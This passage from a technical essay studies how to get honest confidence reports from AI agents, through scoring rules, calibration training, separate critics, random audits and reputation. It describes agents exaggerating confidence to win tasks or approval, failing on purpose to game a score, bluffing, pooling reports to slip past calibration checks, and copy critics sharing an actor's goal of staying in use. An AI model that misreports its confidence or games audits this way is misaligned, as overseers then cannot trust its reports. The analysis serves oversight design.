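Chen and colleagues assume that experts have no preference between the options. An agent that wants a task still gains by improving its chances of getting it, even if the platform can score every report.

In the running example, the first agent has a belief of 0.62 and its rival has reported 0.70. Suppose the higher report gets the task 90% of the time and an audit grades both agents every time. The first agent can raise its chance of getting the task from 10% to 90% by reporting 0.71. Its expected benefit then rises by 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, still well above the 0.0081 it loses in accuracy.

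To make this lie unprofitable, the platform would have to let the higher report win at most about 58% of the time. If the rival's report is honest, the chosen agent would then succeed 66.6% of the time, compared with 66% if the platform tossed a coin and 70% if it always chose the rival. Even this limit wouldn't deter an agent whose belief is only 0.01 below the winning report.

Dividing by the selection probability doesn't help when the benefit belongs to the agent itself, because the platform can scale only the payments it makes, as Lovén and colleagues point out. If the platform can measure and deduct the benefit, it can combine that deduction with random tests, which supply the missing outcomes.

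### Asking for a recommendation

A decision maker who only wants the best option can ask for a recommendation instead of a full set of probabilities. Chen and colleagues show that a single expert can be given a reason to recommend the option the decision maker would prefer, without a lottery. This works for a broad class of preferences, including those of anyone who wants the highest expected value. In the software example, the platform could pay the agent a reward of 1 if its recommended method succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent would expect 0.6 from recommending A and 0.1 from recommending B.

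The platform can learn a little more than the name of the recommended method. Lovén and colleagues summarise a 2020 result by Oesterheld and Conitzer: when reports determine the decision, only the expected utility of the recommended action can be elicited truthfully. For a method that either succeeds or fails, this is its probability of success, so the agent can have a reason to report 0.6 for A, the method it recommends, but the platform can't also get an honest probability for B.

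When a task has more than two possible results, the user can't rely on the agent to report even the recommended method's probabilities truthfully. Suppose a complete repair is worth $100, a partial repair $40 and a failure nothing. A method with a 50% chance of a complete repair and a 50% chance of failure has an expected value of $50. So does one with a 30% chance of a complete repair, a 50% chance of a partial repair and a 20% chance of failure. The agent can have a reason to report the $50 truthfully, but not the probabilities behind it. A user who needs to know the risk of failure would have to find it out another way.

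A payment for success can also limit the damage from a selection benefit. Suppose the platform asks the first agent in the running example who should do the task, and pays it 1 if the task succeeds, whoever does it. If the agent believes the rival's report of 0.70, it expects 0.70 from recommending the rival and 0.62 + 0.05 = 0.67 from recommending itself, so it recommends the rival. It would keep the task only if the rival's chance of success were less than 0.05 above its own. Under plain Brier scoring with k = 1, it would take the task from an honest rival whose chance was up to about 0.22 higher. But the agent has to know the rival's chance of success, and a rival that exaggerates can still win the recommendation.

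## Making the score count for a trained model

A score changes a model's reports only if the model, or the process that shapes it, responds to the score. A designer can explain the scoring in the model's instructions, as Zhou and colleagues did, or use the score as the reward during training.

Stating the payoff can be used with any model and takes effect immediately, but the model has to act as if the points mattered and work out which report earns the most. Zhou and colleagues' models usually found the highest-earning report when they had a tool that listed the payoffs, but Wang and colleagues' models barely responded to larger penalties.

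Training makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely, so the model doesn't need to understand the payoff. This requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and many tasks with gradable results. It also depends on the trained behavior persisting on tasks that nobody scores.

### From a graded answer to a reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to answer well and to report its confidence accurately at the same time. Their method works as follows:

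1. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states a confidence r.
2. A program grades the answer, which sets y to 1 or 0.
3. The model receives a reward of y − (r − y)², which is 1 for a correct answer minus the Brier loss.
4. The model responds to the same question several times, and training makes the responses that beat the group's average reward more likely.

Nobody has to know p. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, repeated training moves the model's reports towards its actual success rate.

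The reward for correctness is necessary because a model rewarded only for accurate self-reports would do best by failing on purpose, as under compensated scoring. If a correct answer also earns 1 point, a model that believes it has a probability p = 0.62 of answering correctly has an expected score, for an honest attempt, of 0.62 minus the expected Brier loss of 0.2356. That is 0.3844, or p². Failing on purpose and reporting 0 scores 0. Othman and Sandholm found the same formula for choosing between two options.

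If the score counts too much relative to the reward for correct answers, a model can gain by failing on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that a proper score gives no reason to do this as long as a correct answer stated with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer stated the same way. With a score weight of k, the correct answer earns 1 − k and the wrong one earns 0, so k can be at most 1. With k = 2, a model earns more by deliberately failing every question it has less than a 50% chance of getting right. An uncapped logarithmic score violates the condition at any weight, because its penalty for a correct answer stated with no confidence is infinite.

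They trained a small Qwen model with different rewards on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Its accuracy was:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier score, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
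| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With k = 2, the relative drop in accuracy was largest on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some of the models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The effect varied a lot between datasets, though. The same reward hardly changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it to almost zero on another.

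Tan and colleagues also connect this kind of reward to scoring rules stated in instructions. In a quiz that Kalai and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. Suppose a trainer averages the scores from many such quizzes with different values of t, giving each quiz a weight of 2(1 − t) and counting the model's answer only when its stated confidence is above t. The average is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used, so that reward covers all thresholds instead of the single one set by a stated penalty.

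Training only the confidence also prevents deliberate failure. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B answer trivia questions and rate its confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 10. They froze the answers and rewarded only the confidence ratings, using a capped logarithmic score. Expected calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%.

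### Carrying calibration over to new tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, the dataset behind the table above, and tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. They also took a model rewarded only for correctness and trained a separate classifier to predict whether its answers were right.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, new sets | AUROC, new sets |
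|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Model trained on correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Separate classifier for that model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Model trained on correctness and Brier score | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA only slightly, from 63.0% with correctness alone to 62.1%. On new questions, the model trained with the Brier term had a calibration error of 0.21, which is half the untrained model's error but seven times the error on familiar questions. Training on correctness alone made calibration on new questions worse than it was before training.

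Part of the improvement came from having the model analyze its uncertainty in writing. Adding only this instruction to the model trained on correctness reduced its HotpotQA calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. Training with the Brier term but without the analysis reduced it to 0.09. The instruction didn't mention a payoff, so these results don't show how training compares with telling the model about a reward.

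The results of Bani-Harouni and colleagues also carried over unevenly to other kinds of questions. After training on trivia, the model's calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions. On common-sense questions it stayed at about 0.29, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) presents a method meant to close such gaps by adjusting a model's confidence on new questions without needing their answers.

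All of these tests moved from one kind of question to another, whereas *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* applies a Brier reward to multi-step tasks, scoring the confidence an agent states at each step against the final result. On simulated household tasks, four versions of the reward reduced calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds, as its average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. The reports also became more useful, since among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but not to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

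That study separately compared six forms of the confidence reward, including one that isn't a proper score, on recorded shopping tasks. It found no clear difference in AUROC, but AUROC doesn't measure calibration.

Several 2026 methods try to fix weaknesses in the basic design. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, show that when a model is overconfident, changes that improve its accuracy tend to worsen its calibration. They therefore reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, so that each reward adjusts only its own part of the output. On five sets of mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.435 to 0.128. Accuracy was as good as with training on correctness alone and 4.3% higher than with Damani and colleagues' method. *RL-ARC* (2026) instead adds the model's confidence in its reasoning to the reward.

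Another weakness is that models tend to state only a few confidence levels. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that, on programming problems, models give the same few numbers to correct and incorrect answers even after calibration training. It therefore takes the confidence from the model's output probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trains the model on examples with a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning, which can't reward a number the model never states.

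### When training also rewards approval

These experiments grade every answer, whatever confidence the model states. If an agent needs approval before it can act, a low report may keep it from attempting the task and earning any reward for correctness. The correctness reward then becomes a benefit of being selected.

Suppose the agent with a belief of 0.62 needs to report 0.71 to get approval, and earns 1 if it then succeeds. Approval raises its expected reward by 0.62, while exaggerating lowers its expected score by only 0.0081 when k = 1. Every agent with a belief between 0.23 and 0.71 likewise gains by exaggerating. Raising the correctness reward and k together doesn't help, because the value of approval rises with them. A trainer can remove the gain from exaggerating by running and grading refused attempts in a test environment and giving them the same reward for correctness.

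Approval may still carry its own reward, for example if human raters prefer agents that don't stop to ask permission. Lovén and colleagues analyse this case for policy-gradient training, which tries out varied outputs and shifts the model towards those that earn more reward. Suppose an agent's reports scatter evenly around an average equal to its belief. A report slightly above the belief loses as much Brier score as one equally far below it, so the score doesn't push the average either way. But higher reports get approval more often, so any approval reward, however small, pushes the average up and moves the agent away from honest reporting.

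Suppose b = 0.05, k = 1 and the cutoff is 0.71, and the reports of the agent with a belief of 0.62 follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. At first, only about 4% of them reach the cutoff. Training then raises the average report to about 0.75, where the growing loss of accuracy balances the gain from approval. The average ends up above 0.71 because the reports vary, so they clear the cutoff reliably only if the average is some margin above it.

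If the standard deviation is 0.01 instead, the agent almost never reports 0.71 by chance, so training has almost nothing to reinforce and the average stays near 0.62. Lovén and colleagues make this qualification themselves. Honesty remains a local peak in the payoff when the cutoff is sharp, so a method that makes only small improvements can stay there. A gradual approval rule removes the peak at the honest report.

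Their proof applies to the Brier score, to an approval rule that never favours lower reports, and to reports whose random variation is symmetric, has a single peak of a suitable shape and can produce any number, even one below 0 or above 1. A language model's stated confidence doesn't meet the last condition. They show that this matters using an agent that has a belief of 0.2, must report a number between 0 and 1, and faces a cutoff of 0.7. With k = 1, exaggerating raises its payoff if approval is worth more than 0.25, but training at first pushes its reports down unless approval is worth more than about 7.6. The result therefore identifies a pressure towards exaggeration but doesn't prove that every trained language model will exaggerate.

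Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from an earlier version during training. If that version was calibrated and stays fixed, the penalty limits how much the model learns to exaggerate. If developers replace the earlier version with the latest model after each round, the penalty only slows the growth of exaggeration.

### Selecting answers for approval

Lovén and colleagues tested the payoff with Best-of-N selection, in which a program generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest payoff. This imitates the selection that happens in training but leaves the model unchanged.

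Qwen-2.5-7B answered 100 tasks: 40 in arithmetic, 30 on facts and 30 in programming. For each answer, the program calculated the Brier score and added a bonus if the model's confidence reached a cutoff. The 540 configurations combined six values of N from 1 to 32, six bonuses from 0 to 4 times the score weight, three cutoffs and five random seeds. The researchers estimated the model's real chance of success on each task from 20 separate attempts.

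The researchers had planned to use the model's stated confidence, but in an earlier run it was 1 for 93% of the selected answers and 0.95 for the rest. They used an average of the model's token probabilities instead.

All five predictions held. In the table, d is the size of a difference, measured in standard deviations, and 0.8 is usually considered large.

| Prediction | Result with N = 32 | Effect |
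|---|---|---|
| The bonus worsens calibration | Brier loss 0.113 higher with the largest bonus than with none (41%) | d = 1.10 |
| A larger bonus brings more exaggeration | Rank correlation of 0.89 | z = 3.76 |
| Confidences gather just above the cutoff | 65.8% within 0.1 above it, compared with 18.6% without selection | z = 30.2 |
| Exaggeration is greatest on tasks below the cutoff | 59 times as large as on other tasks | d = 5.35 |
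| Without the bonus, selection improves calibration | Brier loss 0.277 lower than without selection (50%) | d = 1.31 |

The largest effect is the least informative about the incentive. Lovén and colleagues warn that their calculation inflates this effect, because it compares individual answers instead of tasks and because exaggeration on the easier tasks is close to zero by construction. The effect was also just as large (d = 6.47) when the program picked answers at random, so it reflects the model's ordinary overconfidence on hard tasks. The bonus's effect on calibration and the clustering above the cutoff both disappeared under random selection, so they are better evidence about the incentive.

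The researchers changed the tests for the first two predictions from their original plan and published both versions. All five predictions held again in full repeats with Gemma 2 and Yi models, where the bonus worsened calibration (d = 0.76 and d = 1.06).

Still, a program that rewards clearing a cutoff will almost inevitably pick more answers that clear it. The program also had access to whether each answer was correct when it chose, unlike an agent making a report. The experiment shows how much a known payoff distorts calibration when answers are selected for that payoff. Lovén and colleagues leave open whether policy-gradient training produces the same pattern.

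### Fixing the rules in advance

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies that change the structure of the system instead of the score. One is commitment, in which the principal fixes, before any report, which actions the agent may take alone. On all other tasks, and whenever its chance of success is below the bar, the agent must hand the task to a delegate, such as a person or a more capable model. The agent loses some autonomy, but its actions stay useful and its reports stay honest, as long as the delegate does the task well and something stops the agent from breaking the rules.

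Commitment doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. An agent with a belief of 0.62 would still gain by reporting 0.71, so honesty depends entirely on enforcement. Some rules are easy to enforce. A permission system, for example, can stop a coding agent from changing payment software whatever the agent reports. But a rule that depends on the agent's belief is as hard to enforce as honest reporting, because only the agent knows that belief. Commitment therefore works best where the principal can decide from the type of task alone.

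### Having a separate predictor make the report

The other remedy is to separate the roles. One system chooses the action and another, the critic, reports the action's chance of success. The critic is rewarded only for accuracy, so it does best by reporting what it believes. If the reported chance is below the threshold, nobody carries out the action.

This removes the incentive without requiring anyone to measure b, but it assumes that the critic knows as much about the action's chances of success as the system that chose the action. Small gaps in the critic's knowledge can affect approvals more than they affect its score. Suppose the system's beliefs about success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the bar for approval is 0.70, and the critic's estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. This error adds only 0.0025 to the critic's average Brier loss, but it leads the critic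 to wrongly approve 2.5% of all tasks. Halving the error cuts the extra loss to a quarter but only halves the wrong approvals. A developer should therefore check a critic's mistakes near the bar as well as its average score.

A separate predictor seems to lose more knowledge when the tasks are unfamiliar. In the HotpotQA experiment of Damani and colleagues, the separate classifier was almost as good as the model's own report on familiar questions, but worse on new ones, with an AUROC of 0.58 compared with 0.68. On familiar mathematics problems the classifier did better than the model's own report, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. Bani-Harouni and colleagues found a similar pattern with a probe that read the model's internal activity. The probe was slightly better calibrated than the model's trained reports on trivia, but its calibration error was higher on medical questions (0.210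 compared with 0.115) and common-sense questions (0.482 compared with 0.293).

These comparisons don't isolate private knowledge, because the developers also trained the predictors differently from the self-reporting models. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model may generalise better because it reasons about its uncertainty, has to keep adjusting to its own improving performance during training, or can reuse what it worked out while answering.

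A critic should at least see the actor's reasoning as well as the finished work, because code that fails can still look convincing. But if the actor's training rewards approval, the actor can learn to write reasoning that persuades the critic, which distorts the report even though the critic has no reason to exaggerate.

Ma and colleagues' method separates answering from stating confidence within one model, so the part that states confidence can draw on everything the model worked out. A trainer could extend this by applying any reward for approval only to the answer. But both parts use the same weights, so rewarding the answer could still change how the model reports its confidence. Ma and colleagues didn't include a reward for approval, so their results don't show whether the separation would hold with one.

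Using a copy of the actor also keeps the actor's knowledge, but the copy can still have a stake in the result even if it receives no reward for the current assignment. If earlier training taught the actor to sound capable, or gave it a goal such as staying in use, the copy has the same habit or goal. It may also treat the actor's success as its own. Even without these motives, a copy can repeat the actor's mistakes. In the software tests described earlier, separate instances of the same models judged the work and were still heavily overconfident.

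A safer critic would start from a version of the model saved before any training that rewarded approval, and would train only on graded results. Damani and colleagues came close to this by starting their classifier from the same untrained base model as the actor. The developer then has to train and run two large models, and retrain the critic as the actor's abilities change.

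## Checking reports against performance on held-out tasks

Scores, deductions and separately trained critics all need graded results. Ordinary work supplies few, so the platform has to run audits. The audits should use held-out tasks, whose answers the model hasn't seen in training and can't look up.

### How to run an audit

The procedure below follows the one in the payment schemes of Zhou and colleagues, who assume a reliable grader. The fourth step makes that assumption explicit.

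1. Fix the share of tasks to audit before seeing any reports.
2. After the reports come in, pick the tasks to audit at random.
3. Grade every agent's attempt on the same terms, including attempts by agents that didn't win the task.
4. Use a grading method that the agent can't influence.
5. Divide each audited score by the probability of auditing it, and count unaudited scores as zero.

Each step removes a way to gain from a false report. In the running example, if the platform deducts the selection benefit of 0.05, the agent with a belief of 0.62 has no reason to report 0.71.

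If a reviewer reads the reports first and audits half of those above 0.70 but only a tenth of the rest, the agent is more likely to earn a score by reporting high. Without weighting, it expects 0.1 × 0.7644 = 0.076 from reporting honestly and 0.5 × 0.7563 = 0.378 from reporting 0.71. Dividing each score by the audit rate for that report would restore the incentive for honesty, but a reviewer who picks whatever looks suspicious doesn't know that rate.

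Audits that follow complaints are not random either. If failures are twice as likely as successes to be audited, the agent's best report under an unweighted score is 0.62 / (0.62 + 2 × 0.38) = 0.45, far below the 0.62 chance of success it believes it has.

If the platform grades only the winner, the agent gets nothing for an honest report of 0.62 and an expected score of 0.7563 for reporting 0.71. The score is now a new benefit of being selected, 15 times as large as the one the platform deducted.

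The weighting matters most when some payments depend on audits and others don't. In the pivot scheme, the winner always pays a charge equal to its rival's report, but it receives credit for success only if it is audited. If the rival reports 0.70 and the audit rate is 10%, an agent that believes its chance of success is 0.75 would expect an unweighted credit of only 0.075. That is less than the 0.70 charge, so the agent would try to lose. Multiplying the credit by 10 in audited cases restores the expected credit to 0.75.

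Weighting also corrects the platform's own statistics. Suppose there are equal numbers of assigned and refused tasks, and the platform grades all the assigned ones but only a tenth of the refused ones. If the agent succeeds on 85% of assigned tasks and 45% of refused tasks, its success rate on the graded tasks is 81%, but its true rate across all tasks is 65%.

### How many tasks it takes

Suppose an agent reports 0.71 on a class of tasks, and the platform wants to know whether it succeeds 71% of the time or only 61%. A simple test is to conclude that the agent exaggerates if its success rate in the audit is below the midpoint, 66%. Luck can push the rate across the midpoint in either direction. Lovén and colleagues show that the probability of each error is at most e^(−KΔ²/2), where K is the number of graded tasks and Δ is the size of the exaggeration. Keeping both errors at or below 5%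 therefore requires

K ≥ 2 ln(20) / Δ² = 5.99 / Δ².

Detecting an exaggeration of 0.10 takes about 600 tasks, and detecting one of 0.05 takes about 2,400. Half the exaggeration takes four times as many tasks because the random error in the success rate must also be halved, and that error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks.

| Exaggeration | Graded tasks, guaranteed bound | Graded tasks, normal approximation | Graded tasks if the agent claims certainty |
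|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 150 | 70 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 600 | 270 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 2,400 | 1,080 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 60,000 | 27,000 | 299 |

The bound is conservative, since the usual bell-curve approximation gives less than half as many tasks, even for a success rate near 50%, where results vary most. But Lovén and colleagues prove that for reports well away from 0 and 1, the number of tasks needed must grow with the inverse square of the exaggeration, whatever test is used. Claims of certainty are much easier to check, because a single failure disproves them. The last column gives the number of tasks needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and this number only doubles when the exaggeration halves.

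If the platform audits 10% of tasks, it needs 6,000 tasks to get 600 graded ones. It also needs 600 graded tasks for each group of reports it wants to check. Exaggerated reports cluster just above a cutoff, so that range is worth testing separately. If 5% of reports fall in that range, the platform needs 12,000 random audits to get 600 graded tasks from it.

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated eight equally good systems working on 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. An analysis that ignored the repositories found a false difference between systems 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% for one that grouped tasks by repository. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) counts prompts instead of answers, so ten answers to each of 60 prompts would count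 as 60 rather than 600, because answers to the same prompt tend to share mistakes.

The platform must also choose the number of tasks in advance, or use a method that allows repeated checking. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every one of 3,000 tasks. The interval contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of the runs. A method designed for continuous monitoring did so in 99.5% of the runs, but its intervals were wider.

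Using a model's stated confidence to choose which answers to check improves the accuracy estimate only slightly over random sampling, and can make it worse. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sorts GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions by stated confidence and samples from each group at a known rate. With 200 human labels, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points when the labels were divided in proportion to group size, and 4.56 when they were divided equally. Random sampling would have given about 2.8.

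Aiming audits at past trouble spots can make estimates less reliable than auditing at random. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) simulated cases where the errors had moved without leaving a trace in the records. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 88.9% of the time with aimed audits and 93.9% with uniform random ones. This is especially worrying with an agent that can learn where the auditors look.

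### The price of rare audits

Dividing by a low audit rate makes individual payments erratic. If F is the part of the payment that depends on the audit and ε is the audit rate, its variance is

E[F²] / ε − (E[F])².

When the agent with a belief of 0.62 reports honestly, its Brier score is 0.8556 after a success and 0.6156 after a failure. If the platform audits every task, the variance of the agent's reward is 0.014. If it audits 10% of tasks, the agent receives 8.56 or 6.16 for an audited task and nothing for the others, and the variance rises to 5.39. The reward for any one task then depends far more on whether the platform happens to audit it than on the agent's accuracy.

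The platform can avoid much of this noise. The score is 1 minus the Brier loss, and the 1 doesn't depend on the outcome, so the platform can pay it every time and apply the lottery only to the loss. The agent then receives 1 without an audit, −0.44 after an audited success and −2.84 after an audited failure. The variance falls from 5.39 to 0.64, and the expected payment for every report stays the same.

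Zhou and colleagues measured how the audit rate affects the variance of payments in their two test settings by fixing the reports and replaying the audits at different rates. At a 10% rate, the variance was 15.4 times the full-audit level for web search and 30.1 times for database faults. The platform audited none of the six agents in about 53% of rounds at that rate, as expected (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). At a 70% rate, almost no rounds went without an audit.

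An agent that cares only about its average payment has the same best report at every rate. But a model in training learns from individual rewards, and it needs more attempts to learn when they are noisier. The replay used fixed reports, so it doesn't show how much a model's honesty would suffer.

### Reports that are calibrated but useless

A platform with enough audits can still draw the wrong conclusion by calculating the wrong measure. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one half of its tasks and 60% of the other half, and reports 0.75 on all of them. Like the earlier agent that always reported 0.6, it is perfectly calibrated on average. Compare it with a model that has the same abilities and reports 0.90 and 0.60:

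| Measure | Always reports 0.75 | Reports 0.90 and 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average report on successes minus failures | 0 | 0.12 |
| Expected Brier loss | 0.1875 | 0.165 |

If an honest rival has a 0.70 chance on every task, the first model wins them all, and the platform's success rate is 75%. With the second model's reports, the rival would get the harder half and the success rate would be 80%.

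Both measures of discrimination show the problem immediately, but the Brier loss shows it only by comparison, since a model with a true 75% chance on every task would also score 0.1875. Dey and colleagues distinguish the two cases by splitting the loss into three parts: the randomness in the outcomes, the differences between tasks that the report doesn't reflect, and the error in the reported number. For the model that always reports 0.75, these are 0.165, 0.0225 and 0. Recalibrating the reports can reduce only the last part, which is already zero.

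Finding the hidden part requires information beyond the reports, such as the type of task. Dey and colleagues' test checks whether features of a task predict the gap between outcome and report. In this example, the model scores 15 points above its report on one half of the tasks and 15 points below it on the other. By the earlier bound, confirming a gap of that size requires about 270 graded tasks in each half. Even then, the audit shows only that the model performs better on one half than on the other. The model may have been unable to tell the two kinds of task apart, or it may have known the difference and reported 0.75 anyway.

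The model can have a reason to report the same probability for easier and harder tasks. Suppose the cutoff is 0.70, b = 0.05 and k = 1, with no deduction. The model could report 0.90 on the easier half and 0.71 on the harder half, but it would succeed on only 60% of the tasks where it reported 0.71, and a calibration check would expose the gap. Reporting 0.75 everywhere loses it 0.0225 per task in accuracy, still slightly less than the 0.025 per task it gains by clearing the cutoff on the harder half, and leaves no calibration error. Lovén and colleagues point out that the usual checks, including expected calibration error and plots of success rate against stated confidence, can all miss this kind of pooling.

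### Whether a track record can replace audits

Audits cost money, so a user may prefer to judge an agent by its past work. Arghal and colleagues analyze what reputation alone can achieve in the Confidence Game, the two-round game they also used to test a language model. Only the prospect of losing the next fee restrains the agent from misreporting, and the user sees a result only when she delegates a task.

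Suppose the user expects every agent to be honest. She then takes a high report to mean that the task is easy, and since easy tasks fail 15% of the time, she puts any failure down to bad luck. A strategic agent, one that cares only about fees, can therefore report high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and lose no trust when it fails. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium in either round, meaning that it can't last once both sides respond to each other's behaviour.

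How often the agent bluffs, or reports high confidence on a hard task, depends on what a failure would do to its reputation. At the prices in their experiment, the user follows a high report only if the odds are at least 1.8 to 1 that it comes from an easy task and not from a bluff. There are three cases in which she starts out trusting high reports:

- **Her trust survives a failure.** Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent is honest and a 90% chance that it has high ability. Even after a failure, the odds for its next high report are about 9 to 1. A strategic agent bluffs on every hard task.
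- **Her trust survives a success but not a failure.** Suppose she puts the chances at 50% for honesty and 70% for high ability. If strategic agents always bluffed, a failure would cut the odds from 3.3 to 1.3. Since a bluff fails 85% of the time, the agent bluffs on every hard task if the current fee matters to it more than 0.85 times as much as the next one. Otherwise it bluffs on about 47% of them.
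- **Her trust survives neither.** Honest agents send fewer high reports, so a high report is itself a sign of dishonesty, and here even a success doesn't make up for it. The agent always bluffs if the current fee matters more than the next one, and sometimes bluffs if it matters less.

At the 47% bluffing rate in the second case, one failure leaves the user exactly undecided about trusting the agent again. If the agent puts 30% of the weight on the current fee and 70% on the next, the user forgives a failure about half the time, which makes bluffing and honesty equally attractive to the agent. She forgives a more patient agent more often, so it doesn't bluff any less. A better reputation for honesty and ability leads the agent to bluff more.

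Under-reporting occurs only if the user believes that honest agents are a minority. In under-reporting equilibria, a strategic agent reports low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some hard ones. Honest agents report high confidence on every easy task, so strategic agents have to outnumber them to reverse the meaning of the report. Changing the fee can't remove this requirement, because it concerns only the user's beliefs.

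The model leaves out some of what a real user could do, because its user never delegates a task just to learn about the agent, and its second round represents the whole future. A long record of failures is harder to explain by bad luck than a single failure. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard and it bluffs on 56% of those, the average rate in the experiment. Its high reports then come true 60% of the time instead of 85%, and the bound of Lovén and colleagues implies that about 95 delegated tasks are enough to tell the difference.

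The agent's track record covers only the tasks the user chose to delegate. If she delegates only the tasks the agent says it can do, she won't discover which of the tasks it called hard are actually easy, and an agent that expects to fail at a task can hide its weakness by reporting low confidence. To learn about the tasks she would otherwise withhold, she has to audit the agent by delegating a random share of them.

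### When the task mix changes

An audit describes one model on one set of tasks. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%, but the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For the narrowest range, one year either way, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%.

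Correcting a model's reports by their average error fails when the mix of easy and hard tasks changes. Suppose a model's reports are 25 points too high on hard tasks and 5 points too low on easy ones. With equal numbers of each, the reports in the audit are 10 points too high on average. If hard tasks grow to 80% of the work, the average rises to 19 points, although the model hasn't changed how it reports.

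More elaborate corrections have the same limit. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a calibrator that predicts an agent's success from the record of its work. Trained on one set of factual questions, it worked well on similar sets, but a calibrator trained on multiple-choice reasoning questions did worse on open-ended mathematics and expert-level problems than one trained on those problems. A platform should therefore keep drawing audit tasks from its current work and report the results by type of task.

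### When the model changes

A company can also change a model without changing its name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but none publishes enough information for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it.

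*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 model services over more than four months. The checks detected 37 changes, 34 of them in services running open-weight models, which users might have expected to stay the same.

Some of what auditors learn about a model still holds after the model is updated. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) found that a confidence calibrator still helped when applied to later training stages of a model under one training method. It became less consistent at later stages under another method, which had changed how the model reasoned about its confidence.

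The statistical guarantee no longer holds when the model is updated, because results from the old version can't establish anything certain about the new one. Ameur and colleagues' continuous monitoring method, for instance, assumes a single agent that doesn't change. If a platform can grade 200 tasks between updates, it can detect only exaggerations of about 0.17 or more under the earlier bound. Keeping the same model version, where the provider allows it, gives audit results time to accumulate.

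### When the test items leak

Reusing audit tasks saves effort but makes it more likely that the model has seen the answers, which can make an exaggerated report look honest. Suppose a model succeeds on 62% of new tasks but reports a success rate of 71%. If 24% of the audit tasks have leaked and the model solves all of those, its success rate in the audit is 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.62 ≈ 0.71, which matches its report.

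Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, looked for ways that answers could leak in nine test set-ups from a public ranking of AI agents. They considered three routes: answers available for training, answers an agent could look up during the test, and answers exposed by the testing software. They could not rule out any route in any set-up, and they confirmed leaks through the testing software in four. They also ran 40 web searches about 20 software bugs from a widely used benchmark. Seven searches led directly to the solution and 23 to part of it.

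It is less clear how much leaks raise scores. Yang and colleagues compared benchmark bugs with similar non-benchmark bugs from the same projects. Without any tools, GPT-4.1 named a file that needed fixing for 71% of the benchmark bugs and 61% of the others. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to 23 points, so the difference could be due to chance. If the agent can't reach the grading files, recent tasks from the platform's own work avoid most of the problem, because nobody has published their solutions.

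### When the grader is wrong

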